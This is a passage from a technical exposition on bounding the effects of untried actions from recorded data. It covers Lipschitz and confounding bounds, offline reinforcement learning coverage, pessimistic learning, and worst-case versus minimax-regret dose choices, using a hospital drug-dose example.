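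If a Lipschitz condition limits the change in recovery to L = 0.15 per unit of dose, recovery at dose 4 can differ from recovery at dose 2 by at most 0.30, so it is between 0.38 and 0.98. The other two doses are further from dose 4, so they give wider ranges.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the bounds. The table shows this narrowing for dose 4 and for the policy that gives that dose to a fifth of the patients.

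| Assumption about recovery | Dose 4 | Policy | Worlds still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.544 to 0.744 | A and B |
| Monotone | 0.68 to 1 | 0.680 to 0.744 | B |
| Concave | 0 to 0.84 | 0.544 to 0.712 | A |
| Monotone and concave | 0.68 to 0.84 | 0.680 to 0.712 | Neither |
| Lipschitz with L = 0.15 | 0.38 to 0.98 | 0.620 to 0.740 | B |

If recovery can't change by more than 0.15 per unit, the system's belief of 0.10 is false, and nobody had to take dose 4 to find that out. But dose 4 may still be better or worse than dose 2. A smaller L would not settle this, because the range extends equally far above and below 0.68 until it reaches 0 or 1. The condition also can't show that dose 4 is better than no drug, because that would take an L below 0.09, and the records already contain a change of 0.10 between doses 0 and 1.

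Monotonicity ranks the doses only by assuming that a larger dose never does more harm than good, which is the point in dispute. Manski (2023), in *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage*, assumes instead that the benefit and the harm each grow with the dose, which is more believable for drugs. Each patient has one threshold dose at which the drug starts to prevent the disease and another at which it starts to cause an adverse effect. Either threshold may be higher than any available dose.

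In his example, a trial has tested doses 0 and 2 of a drug but not dose 1. A patient's welfare is 1, minus 0.75 if the patient has the disease and minus 0.25 if the patient has an adverse effect. Between dose 0 and dose 2, the share of patients with the disease falls from 75 to 25 per cent, and the share with adverse effects rises from zero to 67 per cent. At dose 1, each share must lie between these values. In the worst case, dose 1 prevents no more disease than dose 0 but causes as many adverse effects as dose 2, which gives an average welfare of 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.27. In the best case, it prevents as much disease as dose 2 and causes no adverse effects, which gives 1 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.81.

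Dose 1 lies between two tested doses, but no dose above dose 4 has been tested, so for dose 4 the assumption gives only an upper limit on recovery. If dose 2 poisons 5 per cent of patients, dose 4 poisons at least as many, so at most 95 per cent can recover. But dose 4 might poison everyone. Even so, *Policy Learning with New Treatments* (2022) shows that shape assumptions can produce better policies than choosing only among treatments already tried.

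### Smoothness across patients

Khan and colleagues apply the Lipschitz condition to patients' characteristics instead of doses. Their method is for an action that some kinds of patients have received and others have not. If similar patients do about equally well on the same action, the results of those who received it put bounds on how well the others would have done with it.

Suppose a hospital scores severity from 0 to 1 and gives dose 4 only to patients who score 0.5 or more. On that dose, 90 per cent of patients who score 0.5 recover, and 88 per cent of those who score 0.6 do. Let L be 0.5 per unit of severity, so that the recovery rate differs by at most 0.05 between patients whose scores are 0.1 apart. The rate at 0.5 then implies that at least 0.90 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.80 of patients who score 0.3 would recover on dose 4. The rate at 0.6 implies at least 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.73. Both limits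 hold, so the lower bound is the larger of the two, 0.80.

For the general case, they set up two *linear programs*, which are problems of minimising or maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns t₁, …, tₙ are the expected outcomes of the n patients under the action. The first program minimises

(1/n) Σ π(Xᵢ) · tᵢ,

where the sum covers the patients who could not get the action and π(Xᵢ) is the probability that the target policy would give it to patient i. There are two constraints:

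- tᵢ equals the estimate from the data for every patient who could get the action.
- |tᵢ − tⱼ| ≤ L · d(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of patients, where d is the distance between their characteristics.

The second program maximises the same sum. With n = 10,000 patients there are about 50 million pairs of patients, and a general-purpose solver could need about n⁵ operations, or 10²⁰. Khan and colleagues prove that no solver is needed, because each patient's lower bound is the highest limit implied by any patient who could get the action, as in the severity example. Computing the bounds this way takes about n² operations, or 10⁸.

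The shortcut works because patients without the action add no information about each other. For a patient who scores 0.1, the group at 0.5 directly implies a lower bound of 0.90 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. Going through the patient at 0.3, whose lower bound is 0.80, gives 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.2, which is also 0.70. The distance through another patient is never shorter than the direct distance, so going through one can never give a tighter bound. The shortcut can fail if the analyst also assumes that recovery is monotone in some characteristic.

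The estimated Lipschitz bounds approach the true ones slowly as the number of patients n grows. Their mean squared error shrinks like n^(−2/(k+2)), apart from a logarithmic factor, where k is the number of characteristics. Khan and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. Halving this error takes about 3 times as many patients with one characteristic and 32 times as many with eight. For Manski bounds, it takes only twice as many, because they don't require an estimate of how outcomes vary among the patients who got the action. The slow rate also rules out the standard ways of putting a confidence interval around the Lipschitz bounds.

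Khan and colleagues tested the method on two data sets for which they could work out the right answer. One contained 1,299 records about yeast, each with eight measurements between 0 and 1 and one of four class labels. The action was to guess the class, and a correct guess scored 1. The target policy picked its guess at random according to a statistical model's probabilities. The logging policy was the same, except that it never guessed a class that the model gave a probability below 5 per cent.

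With L = 1, the estimated outcomes almost always varied faster than L allowed, even in samples of 2,000, so no bounds existed. With L = 2, the estimates met the limit in 99.5 per cent of samples of 5,000 but in only 10.6 per cent of samples of 10,000. An analyst with the smaller sample would therefore have had no warning that the limit was probably too strict. With L = 5, the bounds included the true value or missed it by at most 0.01 in 98.4 per cent of the largest samples, compared with 99.2 per cent for Manski bounds. But L = 5 assumes very little, because when two records differ by 0.2 on a single measurement, the outcome for one no longer limits the outcome for the other.

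The other data set came from Yahoo's front page in May 2009, which showed visitors featured articles chosen at random. Khan and colleagues used one hour of data, with 16,628 visits. They discarded some visits to imitate a more cautious logging policy, under which people who seemed unlikely to click saw only the more promising half of the articles. They then evaluated four policies that applied this restriction to fewer people. Between 4.3 and 16.8 per cent of the visits lacked overlap, depending on the policy.

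A statistical model that extrapolated to these visits overestimated how often people would click. The bounds allowed for this error, and with larger values of L they consistently overlapped with the confidence interval from the full random data. With L = 1, they were 73.5 to 91.5 per cent narrower than Manski bounds. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check their answer only because Yahoo had already shown every kind of article to every kind of visitor, and such a check isn't possible for a dangerous action.

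The method also needs some patients who received the action. At the first hospital nobody has received dose 4, so no tᵢ is known and the bounds are again 0 and 1. The system there has to rely on smoothness across doses.

### Cliffs that the data cannot rule out

The system's belief is wrong if L is below 0.29, because recovery would have to fall by 0.58 over two units of dose to reach 0.10. We can conclude from the records only that L is at least 0.10. Khan and colleagues warn that the steepest change in the data is only a lower limit for L, since outcomes may change much faster where there are no data.

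This is a serious problem for dangerous actions, which often become harmful abruptly past some threshold. A dose is harmless until it overwhelms the liver, and a robot arm is safe until it reaches the edge of the table. A limit on how fast outcomes can change assumes that there is no such threshold, and data from the safe side can't test that assumption. Any estimate of L from the records will be the same whether or not the drug becomes toxic at some dose above 2. An analyst who sets L to 0.15 has therefore assumed that World A is false, and the calculation only works out what follows from that assumption.

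Khan and colleagues recommend not settling on one value of L in advance. The analyst should instead work out which values would support a conclusion and then judge whether they are plausible. In the Yahoo study, for example, someone who would adopt one of the policies only if at least 4.5 per cent of visitors clicked could do so if L was at most 0.5. For dose 4, the conclusions change at these points:

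| L per unit of dose | Recovery at dose 4 | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.48 to 0.88 | Smallest value that fits the records |
| 0.11 | 0.46 to 0.90 | World B becomes possible |
| 0.16 | 0.36 to 1 | No upper limit below 1 remains |
| 0.29 | 0.10 to 1 | World A becomes possible |
| 0.34 | 0 to 1 | The condition excludes nothing |

The belief of 0.10 can now be right only if recovery falls almost three times as fast above dose 2 as it ever rose below dose 2. A pharmacologist can investigate this without giving anyone the dose, for instance by checking how steeply related drugs become toxic. The argument relies only on a limit on how fast recovery can fall, so it still holds if the drug's benefits might rise suddenly.

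This reply makes the assumption explicit but doesn't supply the missing evidence. If some related drugs lose 0.30 per unit once they become toxic, an L of 0.29 is quite possible, and the bounds don't rule out the belief. The bounds are most useful when there is independent reason to think that harm builds up gradually. If the concern is that harm begins suddenly at a threshold, an honest choice of L may be so large that the bounds rule out nothing.

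The analyst has to justify the choice of scale as well as the size of the limit. Doctors might find it more natural to count doublings of the dose, which makes dose 4 as far from dose 2 as dose 2 is from dose 1. A limit of 0.15 per doubling puts recovery at dose 4 between 0.53 and 0.83, which excludes World B as well as World A. The records fit this limit too, since the doubling from dose 1 to dose 2 changed recovery by only 0.08.

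### Bounds when the patients were not alike

So far the only problem has been that some or all patients never got the dose. Unmeasured confounding is a different problem, and most bounds for it don't help when nobody got the dose.

Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, give the worst-case version:

P(got the dose and recovered) ≤ r ≤ P(got the dose and recovered) + P(did not get the dose).

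The lower bound assumes that nobody who missed the dose would have recovered on it, and the upper bound assumes that they all would have. At the second hospital, 520 of 10,000 patients got dose 4 and recovered, and 9,400 did not get it, so the bounds are 0.052 and 0.992. If nobody got the dose, the bounds are 0 and 1.

Such bounds cannot show that one of two treatments is better on average, because the data never rule out that each patient would have had the same outcome on either. The bounds of Susmann and colleagues can show this because they assume no unmeasured confounding.

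Bellot and Dhir trained a neural network to produce worst-case bounds directly from a data set. In tests with two yes-or-no variables and 100 records, the network took 9 milliseconds, while an earlier method took more than a second and gave slightly wider bounds. But a faster method can't narrow the true range, which is still 0 to 1 for a dose that nobody took.

An *instrumental variable* can narrow worst-case bounds. It affects which treatment people get, and affects their outcomes only through that treatment. Suppose chance decides which of two wards a patient enters. In one ward, 40 per cent of patients get dose 4, and 36 per cent both get it and recover, so the worst-case formula gives bounds of 0.36 and 0.96. In the other ward, only 5 per cent get the dose and 4 per cent both get it and recover, so the bounds are 0.04 and 0.99. Patients in the two wards are alike on average, so both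 ranges apply to all of them, and recovery at dose 4 is between 0.36 and 0.96. The instrument doesn't help if neither ward ever gives dose 4.

Manski and Pepper's *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* describes a weaker assumption, that one group would do at least as well as another on the same treatment. For example, doctors may know that patients who got dose 4 were at least as sick as the others. At the second hospital, 87 per cent of the dose 4 patients recovered, so the others would have recovered on that dose at least as often. That raises the lower bound from 0.052 to 0.87. Okumura and Usui's *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection* (2014) combines an assumption of this kind with a concave and monotone response to study how schooling affects wages. Its upper bounds are substantially lower than those from assuming concavity and monotonicity alone.

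In a *sensitivity model*, the analyst instead sets a limit on how strong the confounding can be. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which unrecorded factors can multiply or divide a patient's odds of treatment by at most Γ. Severe patients at the second hospital had a 10 per cent chance of getting dose 4. With Γ = 2, the true chance for any one patient in this group is between 5.3 and 18.2 per cent.

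This also limits how different the patients who didn't get the dose can be. Of the severe patients who got it, 15 per cent failed to recover. With Γ = 2, the others would have failed to recover at least half and at most twice as often, so between 70 and 92.5 per cent of them would have recovered. The overall recovery rate of severe patients at dose 4 is therefore between 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.715 and 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.925 = 0.918. Even the lower bound is well above their recovery rate of 0.56 at dose 2. But Hess and colleagues still require overlap, because odds of zero stay at zero, as in Kennedy's method.

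Choosing Γ takes as much judgement as choosing L. Jung and Kang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, avoid the choice by using only the propensity score. They prove that if a share e of a group got the dose, confounding can shift the probability of any outcome by at most 1 − e. This limit is 0.90 for severe patients and 0.98 for mild ones, so loose that we learn little about recovery. Their method is more useful for outcomes with no natural maximum, such as costs, for which Manski bounds don't exist. But it also requires overlap, and its limits get looser as the action gets rarer.

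*Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (Zhang, 2026) deals with both problems at once. It gives an example of two systems that produce identical records, even though a treatment level of zero is the best choice in one and the worst in the other. To limit such disagreements, Zhang assumes that outcomes change gradually with the treatment and that people who received similar treatments are similar in unrecorded ways. The resulting bounds hold even at doses that nobody received, whereas earlier sensitivity models for continuous treatments needed data at the dose in question.

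| Bounds | Allow unmeasured confounding | Informative about a dose nobody took |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz condition across doses | No | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues, across patients | No | No |
| Worst-case bounds in Bellot and Dhir | Yes | No |
| Instrumental variables alone | Yes | No |
| Hess and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Jung and Kang | Yes | No |
| Zhang | Yes | Yes |

Suppose that the patients at the first hospital were not alike, and that a third of them got each of doses 0, 1 and 2. The simplest of Zhang's bounds needs only the assumption of gradual change. Recovery among those who got dose 2 was 0.68, so with L = 0.15, their recovery on dose 4 would have been between 0.38 and 0.98. The range is 0.15 to 1 for those who got dose 1, and 0 to 1 for those who got dose 0. Because of confounding, each range applies only to its own group, so the analyst has to average the three instead of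 applying the narrowest to everyone. The average is 0.18 to 0.99, which still excludes the belief of 0.10. However, L now has to be below about 0.20 to exclude it, instead of 0.29 without confounding.

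## Evaluating plans of many steps from recorded data

Suppose a treatment lasts 20 days, and a hospital's doctors chose between dose 1 and dose 2 each morning by tossing a coin. The hospital now wants to use its records to estimate how many patients would recover if everyone got dose 2 every day. Half of the recorded doses were dose 2, so there is plenty of data on each step of this plan. But only about one patient in a million would have followed the whole plan, because the coin would have had to pick dose 2 on all 20 days.

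### Weights that multiply

Let s₁ be the patient's condition on the first day, a₁ the dose given that day, and so on up to day H. Under a policy π, the probability of a particular course of treatment is

P(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(a_H | s_H).

Inverse probability weighting divides this by the same product for the logging policy π₀. The factors that describe how the patient's condition changes are the same in both products, so they cancel and leave

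w = π(a₁ | s₁)/π₀(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_H | s_H)/π₀(a_H | s_H).

For a plan of 20 days on dose 2, the estimate is right on average but useless in practice. Each ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, so the weight is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The records of 10,000 patients have about a 1 per cent chance of including anyone who followed the plan. If nobody did, the estimated recovery rate is zero. If one patient did and recovered, the estimate is about 105, although a recovery rate can't exceed 1.

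Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this the curse of horizon. If no single ratio exceeds C, their bound on the error grows like √(Cᴴ/n) for n patients and H steps. Plans that stay close to the logging policy avoid this problem. If the logging policy gives dose 2 with probability 0.5 and the plan gives it with probability 0.525, no ratio exceeds 1.05, and no weight over 20 steps exceeds 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65.

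The weight is undefined if a plan includes a step that has probability zero in the logs. No record matches a plan that gives dose 4 on day 10, even if every other day is ordinary. Data for later days may also be missing, because dose 4 may put patients in a condition that no recorded patient was in. The hospital would then have no results for giving patients in that condition even dose 2 on day 11.

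### Coverage of conditions instead of histories

If what happens next depends only on a patient's recorded condition and dose that day, matching whole histories wastes data. An analyst can instead pool the 10,000 patients into 200,000 patient-days, half of them on dose 2. Working backwards, the analyst estimates how patients in each condition fare on the last day, uses those estimates for the day before, and continues to day 1. The result is a *value function* Q(s, a), the expected reward from taking action a in condition s and following the plan from then on.

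How well the records support this calculation depends on the *coverage coefficient*, also known as the concentrability coefficient:

C_π = the largest value of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a) over all conditions s and actions a.

Here d^π(s, a) is the share of patient-days on which the patient would be in condition s and get action a under the plan, and d^D(s, a) is the corresponding share in the records. Under assumptions about the value functions described below, the error bound grows like √(C_π/n). The table compares the two measures for the simplest case, in which all patients are always in the same condition.

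| Plan for 20 days | Largest weight for a whole course | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between doses 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dose 2 with probability 0.525, otherwise dose 1 | 2.65 | 1.05 |
| Dose 2 every day | 1,048,576 | 2 |
| Dose 4 on day 10, dose 2 on the others | Undefined | Infinite |

*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed set of records. A learner that picks the plan with the highest estimate needs *all-policy coverage*, a limit on C_π that holds for every plan it considers, because a poorly covered plan may get the highest estimate by luck. *Single-policy coverage* requires the limit only for one good plan. All-policy coverage can be unattainable even when no action is dangerous. Jiang and Xie describe a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different end point. With two actions and 20 steps there are 2²⁰ end points, so C_π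 is a million or more for at least one plan, whatever the records contain. If some of the plans include dose 4, all-policy coverage also requires records of patients who took it.

Some versions of the coefficient can be finite even for an action that nobody took. Analysts often describe conditions and actions by a list of features, φ, and assume that values are weighted sums of those features. The coefficient is then finite as long as the records vary in every direction of the features that the plan produces. One such coefficient is φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the records. Suppose recovery is a straight line in the dose, so the features are 1 and the dose, and a third of patients got each of doses 0, 1 and 2. The coefficient is 2.5 for dose 2 and 14.5 for dose 4, which no patient got. It measures how precisely the records determine the line, but not whether recovery still follows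 that line at dose 4.

### When covering every step is not enough

Even if someone has taken every action in a plan, the records may not be enough to evaluate it. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assumed that every policy's value is exactly linear in d known features and that the records at each step are spread as evenly over those features as possible. Under these assumptions, ordinary regression would need only a modest amount of data for a single decision. For H decisions in a row, they proved that any method needs on the order of (d/2)ᴴ records in the worst case to estimate a policy's value with even moderate accuracy. With ten features and 20 steps, that is about 95 trillion records.

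The difficulty comes from calculating backward, because each day's estimate relies on the next day's. The plan may lead to combinations of features that magnify the error in that later estimate. If each step back made the error 1.5 times as large, 20 steps would make it more than 3,000 times as large. Wang and colleagues point out that the error need not grow like this if the plan is close enough to the logging policy.

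Their coverage condition concerned only features, which left open whether limiting the coverage coefficient for every policy would be enough. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that it isn't. In their construction, the coefficient is at most 16, there are two actions, and the learner knows that every policy has one of two value functions. The number of records needed still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of conditions, so a thousand times as many conditions require at least ten times as much data. The cause is *over-coverage*, in which the records include conditions that no policy could reach, and these create misleading correlations with the ones that matter. Even when the records come from following actual policies, the amount of data needed grows either with the number of conditions or exponentially in the coefficient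 or the effective length of the plan.

These are worst-case results about estimation. Foster and colleagues note that this kind of coverage always identifies the best policy when there are finitely many conditions and actions, so enough data would eventually reveal it. If a plan includes an uncovered step, no amount of data would reveal whether that plan is the best.

Researchers have since found assumptions that make the problem manageable when the data have good coverage. One older assumption is *Bellman completeness*, which requires that one step of the backward calculation, applied to any candidate value function, always produces another candidate. Jiang and Xie warn that adding candidates can break this condition, so a more flexible model isn't necessarily safer. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) proves, without assuming Bellman completeness,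 that a reasonable number of records is enough if every policy's value is linear in the features, coverage is good, and a single policy collected complete histories instead of isolated steps. It left open whether the calculation could be done in a reasonable time. *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm under the same linearity assumption and its own coverage conditions, using one regression for each step of the plan.

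### Learning only from what the data cover

Pessimistic methods drop the requirement that the data cover every policy. Suppose three patients got dose 4 and all three recovered. The estimated recovery rate is 1, so a learner that compares estimates would give everyone dose 4. A pessimistic learner compares the lower ends of confidence intervals instead. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.22 to 1 for three recoveries out of three, so the learner stays with dose 2, whose lower limit is almost exactly 0.68. Dose 4 would need 19 recoveries out of 19 to overtake dose 2.

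The guarantee behind this has a short proof. Let R(a) be the true recovery rate of action a, R⁻(a) its lower limit, and â the action with the highest lower limit. If all the limits are valid, then for any other action a,

R(a) − R(â) ≤ R(a) − R⁻(â) ≤ R(a) − R⁻(a).

The regret against an action is therefore at most the learner's uncertainty about that action. The regret against dose 2 is close to zero. If nobody has taken dose 4, its lower limit is 0, and in World B the guarantee only limits the regret against it to at most 0.90. So the learner is sure to do about as well as any action the data cover, but it may do much worse than an action missing from the data.

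For plans of many steps, Jiang and Xie describe a method called PEVI that subtracts a penalty b(s, a) at each step of the backward calculation:

Q⁻(s, a) = estimate of (reward + best Q⁻ at the next step) − b(s, a).

The penalty has to be at least as large as the likely error of the estimate. Penalised values are used to score earlier steps, so uncertainty about day 10 also lowers the score of the choices on day 9 that lead there. A large enough penalty on dose 4 therefore keeps the learner away from every plan that includes it. The learner's regret against any other plan is at most twice the other plan's expected total penalty.

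Whether the penalty keeps the learner away from dangerous doses depends on how the analyst calculates it. In the linear version, it is proportional to √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ/n). For the straight line above, the penalty for dose 4 is only about 2.4 times that for dose 2, and both shrink towards zero as patients accumulate on the safe doses. The line predicts a recovery rate of 0.86 at dose 4, so with enough records even a pessimistic learner would prescribe that dose, and in World A it would poison patients. The penalty allows for chance errors in fitting the line but not for the possibility that recovery doesn't follow a line. A separate penalty for each dose would avoid this, because more patients on dose 2 would not reduce the penalty for dose 4.

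Many practical systems instead penalise the logarithm of the ratio of the learned policy's probabilities to the logging policy's. Jiang and Xie consider this weak protection because a logarithm grows slowly. A ratio of a million over a whole course adds only about 14 to the penalty.

With a suitable penalty, pessimism prevents the harm, but the chance of recovery at dose 4 could still be anywhere from 0 to 1, however many patients get dose 2. This range reflects the available evidence better than the system's belief of 0.10, as long as nobody mistakes the lower limit of zero for an estimate. Retraining can make coverage worse. If the hospital later discards its old records and retrains only on patients the pessimistic system treated, it will have no data on doses 0 and 1 either.

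Even when the records cover the best plan, the learner may not be able to find it. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove this with an example that we can read as a choice between two wards. In one ward, the treatment in the records always works. In the other, one of two untried treatments always works, but the learner doesn't know which. Someone who knew which treatments work could cure every patient in either ward, so the value function doesn't show which ward is safe for a learner that knows only the records. The learner has to find out which first choice leads to the ward with the proven treatment. If the only practical clue is a 0.01 difference in an early reward, this takes on the order of 10,000 records, even though the learner has narrowed the value function down to four candidates and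 Bellman completeness holds. Liu and colleagues show that further conditions, such as a clear gap between the best action and the next best, can restore a guarantee.

### Bounds on the value of a plan

Analysts can also report a range for a plan's value, as they can for a single decision. Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, combine a candidate value function q with a candidate weight function w. Without discounting of later rewards, their formula is

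L(w, q) = q(s₁, π) + E[w(s, a) · (r + q(s′, π) − q(s, a))],

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next condition, q(s, π) is the value q assigns to following the plan from condition s, and E is a suitably scaled average over the records. The first term is the value that q predicts for the plan. The second uses the recorded outcomes to correct it. If q is the true value function, the correction averages zero whatever the weights, and L is the plan's true value. If w is the true ratio between how often the plan and the records visit each situation, L is also the true value, whatever q is.

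If a set of candidate value functions includes the true one, an analyst can therefore use the lowest and highest L over that set as bounds, and search for the weights that make them tightest. Likewise, if a set of weight functions includes the true one, the analyst can take the bounds over that set and search for the value function that makes them tightest. But if the plan includes an action that nobody took, the true weight is a ratio with a zero in its denominator, so no set of weight functions can include it. The bounds then depend entirely on the candidate value functions.

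In the one-dose example, let the two candidates be the recovery rates in World A and World B. Both match the records exactly, so the correction is zero for all weights and the interval for dose 4 runs from 0.10 to 0.90. If the analyst leaves World A out, the interval shrinks to the single value 0.90, even if World A is the true world.

Unmeasured confounding is a separate problem that also grows with the length of the plan. If unrecorded factors can shift the odds of each day's dose by at most the earlier limit of Γ = 2, a dose with a recorded probability of one half has a true inverse probability between 1.5 and 3 for any given patient. Over 20 days, these values multiply to a weight anywhere from about 3,300 to 3.5 billion.

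Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the product by using the long-run share of time that a process spends in each condition. They find the lowest and highest average reward among all the shares that fit the records and the limit Γ. Their assumptions rule out hidden factors that respond to earlier actions. They tested the method on a three-by-three grid where an agent earns 1 at the goal and loses 0.3 on hazard squares. Wind sometimes blew the agent west, and the agent that produced the records could sense it but the analyst could not. As the recorded run grew from 250 to 10,000 steps, the estimated bounds stabilized, although larger values of Γ caused more bias in short runs. The test is very small, and the method still requires overlap. Kallus and Zhou recommend using such results to decide whether to collect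 more data or run a trial, not to replace either.

The wind in that grid changed independently at every step, but many hidden factors in medicine persist, such as poverty or an undocumented chronic illness. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) compares bounds that assume a fresh hidden factor at each step with an earlier method that allows the factor to persist. In a grid with 16 squares, the new policy was worth −0.36 if there was no confounding, and the policy that produced the records was worth about −0.50. With fresh factors, the lower bound for the new policy was −0.41, so the new policy was still better. The method that allows persistence gave a lower bound of −2.39, too low to show which policy was better, even though only the first step was confounded. The two methods also limit confounding in different ways, but the bound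 from the method that allows persistence was still unusable for this grid when Bruns-Smith gave both methods the same Γ.

Taufiq derives bounds for sequences of decisions that hold under any confounding, and uses them to test digital twins (simulations of a particular patient or machine). A prediction outside the bounds shows that the simulation is wrong, but one inside them may still be wrong, particularly for actions with wide bounds.

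When an action is missing from the data in only some situations, Tamano proposes using earlier information about each patient. Suppose a hospital gives dose 4 to a fifth of the patients whose illness is mild today and to no severe ones. If half of those who were mild yesterday are severe today, a tenth of yesterday's mild patients get dose 4. The probability of dose 4 is therefore no longer zero once the analyst groups patients by yesterday's condition. But all the results for dose 4 come from patients who are mild today, so the method is unbiased only if the model's error for dose 4 doesn't depend on today's condition, given yesterday's. The method also evaluates single decisions, not whole plans, and can't help if no patient ever gets dose 4.

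### Checking an estimate for a plan with a dangerous step

Before relying on an estimated value for a plan that includes dose 4, a reader can check it in this order:

1. Find the conditions in which the plan would give dose 4, and count the recorded patients who got it in each. A finite coverage coefficient is no substitute for this count.
2. Look at what happens after the dose. If it could put patients in a condition that never occurs in the records, the later steps need evidence too, even if they use only ordinary doses.
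3. Ask how the method filled the gap. It may have scored missing results as zero, extended a formula or subtracted a penalty. If it used a set of candidate models, check that at least one has a toxic threshold between doses 2 and 4.
4. Ask whether the doctors knew something lasting about their patients that they didn't record. If so, bounds that assume a fresh hidden factor every day are too narrow.
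5. Work out what the estimate implies about the dangerous step itself.

The last check is simple arithmetic. Suppose a plan gives everyone dose 2 for five days and then switches those who haven't improved to dose 4. In the records, 70 per cent of patients improve by then, and 85 per cent of those go on to recover, which adds 59.5 percentage points to the plan's recovery rate. The other 30 per cent would get dose 4, so the overall rate is between 59.5 and 89.5 per cent. If an analyst reports 80 per cent, that implies 68 per cent of the patients who switch would recover, and the analyst should be able to explain where that figure came from. If 68 per cent of all patients would recover by staying on dose 2, the switch is worthwhile only if more than 28 per cent of those who get dose 4 recover.

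## Choosing an action when only bounds are known

If the recovery rate changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of dose, then between 38 and 98 per cent of patients would recover on dose 4, compared with 68 per cent on dose 2. These bounds don't show which dose is better, but someone still has to choose one for the next thousand patients. Decision theorists have several rules for such cases, and here the rules lead to different choices.

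### Worst case, regret and expected value

The *worst-case rule*, also called maximin, compares options by the lowest result the bounds allow. Dose 2 yields 0.68 and dose 4 might yield only 0.38, so everyone gets dose 2. Splitting patients between the two doses doesn't change this. If a share s of them gets dose 4, the worst case is 0.68 − 0.30s, which is highest when s is zero. Dose 4's upper bound of 0.98 doesn't affect the choice.

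The *minimax-regret rule* picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Let r be the true recovery rate at dose 4. If r is above 0.68, the best policy would give everyone dose 4, and each patient left on dose 2 loses r − 0.68. Regret is then at most 0.30 × (1 − s). If r is below 0.68, each patient on dose 4 loses 0.68 − r, so regret is at most 0.30 × s. Raising s lowers the first limit and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

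0.30 × (1 − s) = 0.30 × s, which gives s = 0.50.

Half the patients get dose 4, and regret is at most 0.15 per patient. If the bounds are 0 and 1, the equation becomes 0.32 × (1 − s) = 0.68 × s, so 32 per cent of patients get dose 4.

Manski (2008) reports in *Adaptive partial policy innovation* that this rule always divides the patients when the best policy is ambiguous, unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections that do not depend on results. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) credits him with showing that the division remains even when the decision maker knows the bounds exactly, so small samples are not the reason for it.

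The rule gives dose 4 to 32 per cent of patients, even though bounds of 0 and 1 mean that nobody knows anything about it. In World A, 320 of the next thousand patients would get dose 4, and about 186 fewer would recover. The rule amounts to exploration, although learning plays no part in its derivation. Dividing the patients creates overlap. Manski (2025), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, discusses an adaptive version for planners who treat one group of patients after another. In World B, the first thousand patients would show that dose 4 is better, and all later patients could have it. But 25 patients would be enough to tell the two worlds apart, so the rule exposes far more people than learning requires.

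Minimax regret is unfit for dangerous actions because it lets a recovery gained by one patient make up for a recovery lost by another. Giving more weight to the harm reduces the share of patients on dose 4, but no finite weight brings it to zero. With bounds of 0 and 1, the share falls to 4.5 per cent if each recovery lost by giving the dose counts ten times as much as one missed by withholding it, and to 0.5 per cent if it counts a hundred times as much. Only a prohibition brings the share to zero, and that would be a moral objection of the kind Manski allows for. Dividing a population also limits harm only if the harm stays with the people exposed to it. Releasing a pathogen in a third of a country's towns would not confine the damage to those towns.

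A Bayesian decision maker assigns a probability to every value within the bounds and compares averages. If all values between 0.38 and 0.98 are equally likely, dose 4 averages 0.68 and the two doses tie.

| Rule | Share given dose 4 if its bounds are 0.38 and 0.98 | Share if its bounds are 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | None | None |
| Minimax regret, patients divided | 50% | 32% |
| Expected value, all values equally likely | Any share (a tie) | None |

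Unlike the other two rules, expected value weights each possible value by how plausible it is. Suppose pharmacologists gave dose 4 a 95 per cent probability of a 0.90 recovery rate and a 5 per cent probability of a 0.38 rate. Its expected recovery rate would be 0.874, but the worst-case rule would still choose dose 2 because dose 4's rate could be 0.38. *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (Manski, 2005) compares Bayesian rules with minimax regret for planners who face this kind of uncertainty.

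The probabilities are hard to choose because results at dose 2 can't correct them. An action with a small chance of catastrophe can also come out best on average, unless the decision maker has given the catastrophe enough weight.

### Safe policy learning

The worst-case rule is more useful when patients differ, because it can change the treatment for some and keep it the same for others. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this that starts from a *deterministic baseline*, a fixed rule that decided every recorded case. Such a rule leaves no overlap, since two people with the same characteristics always got the same action.

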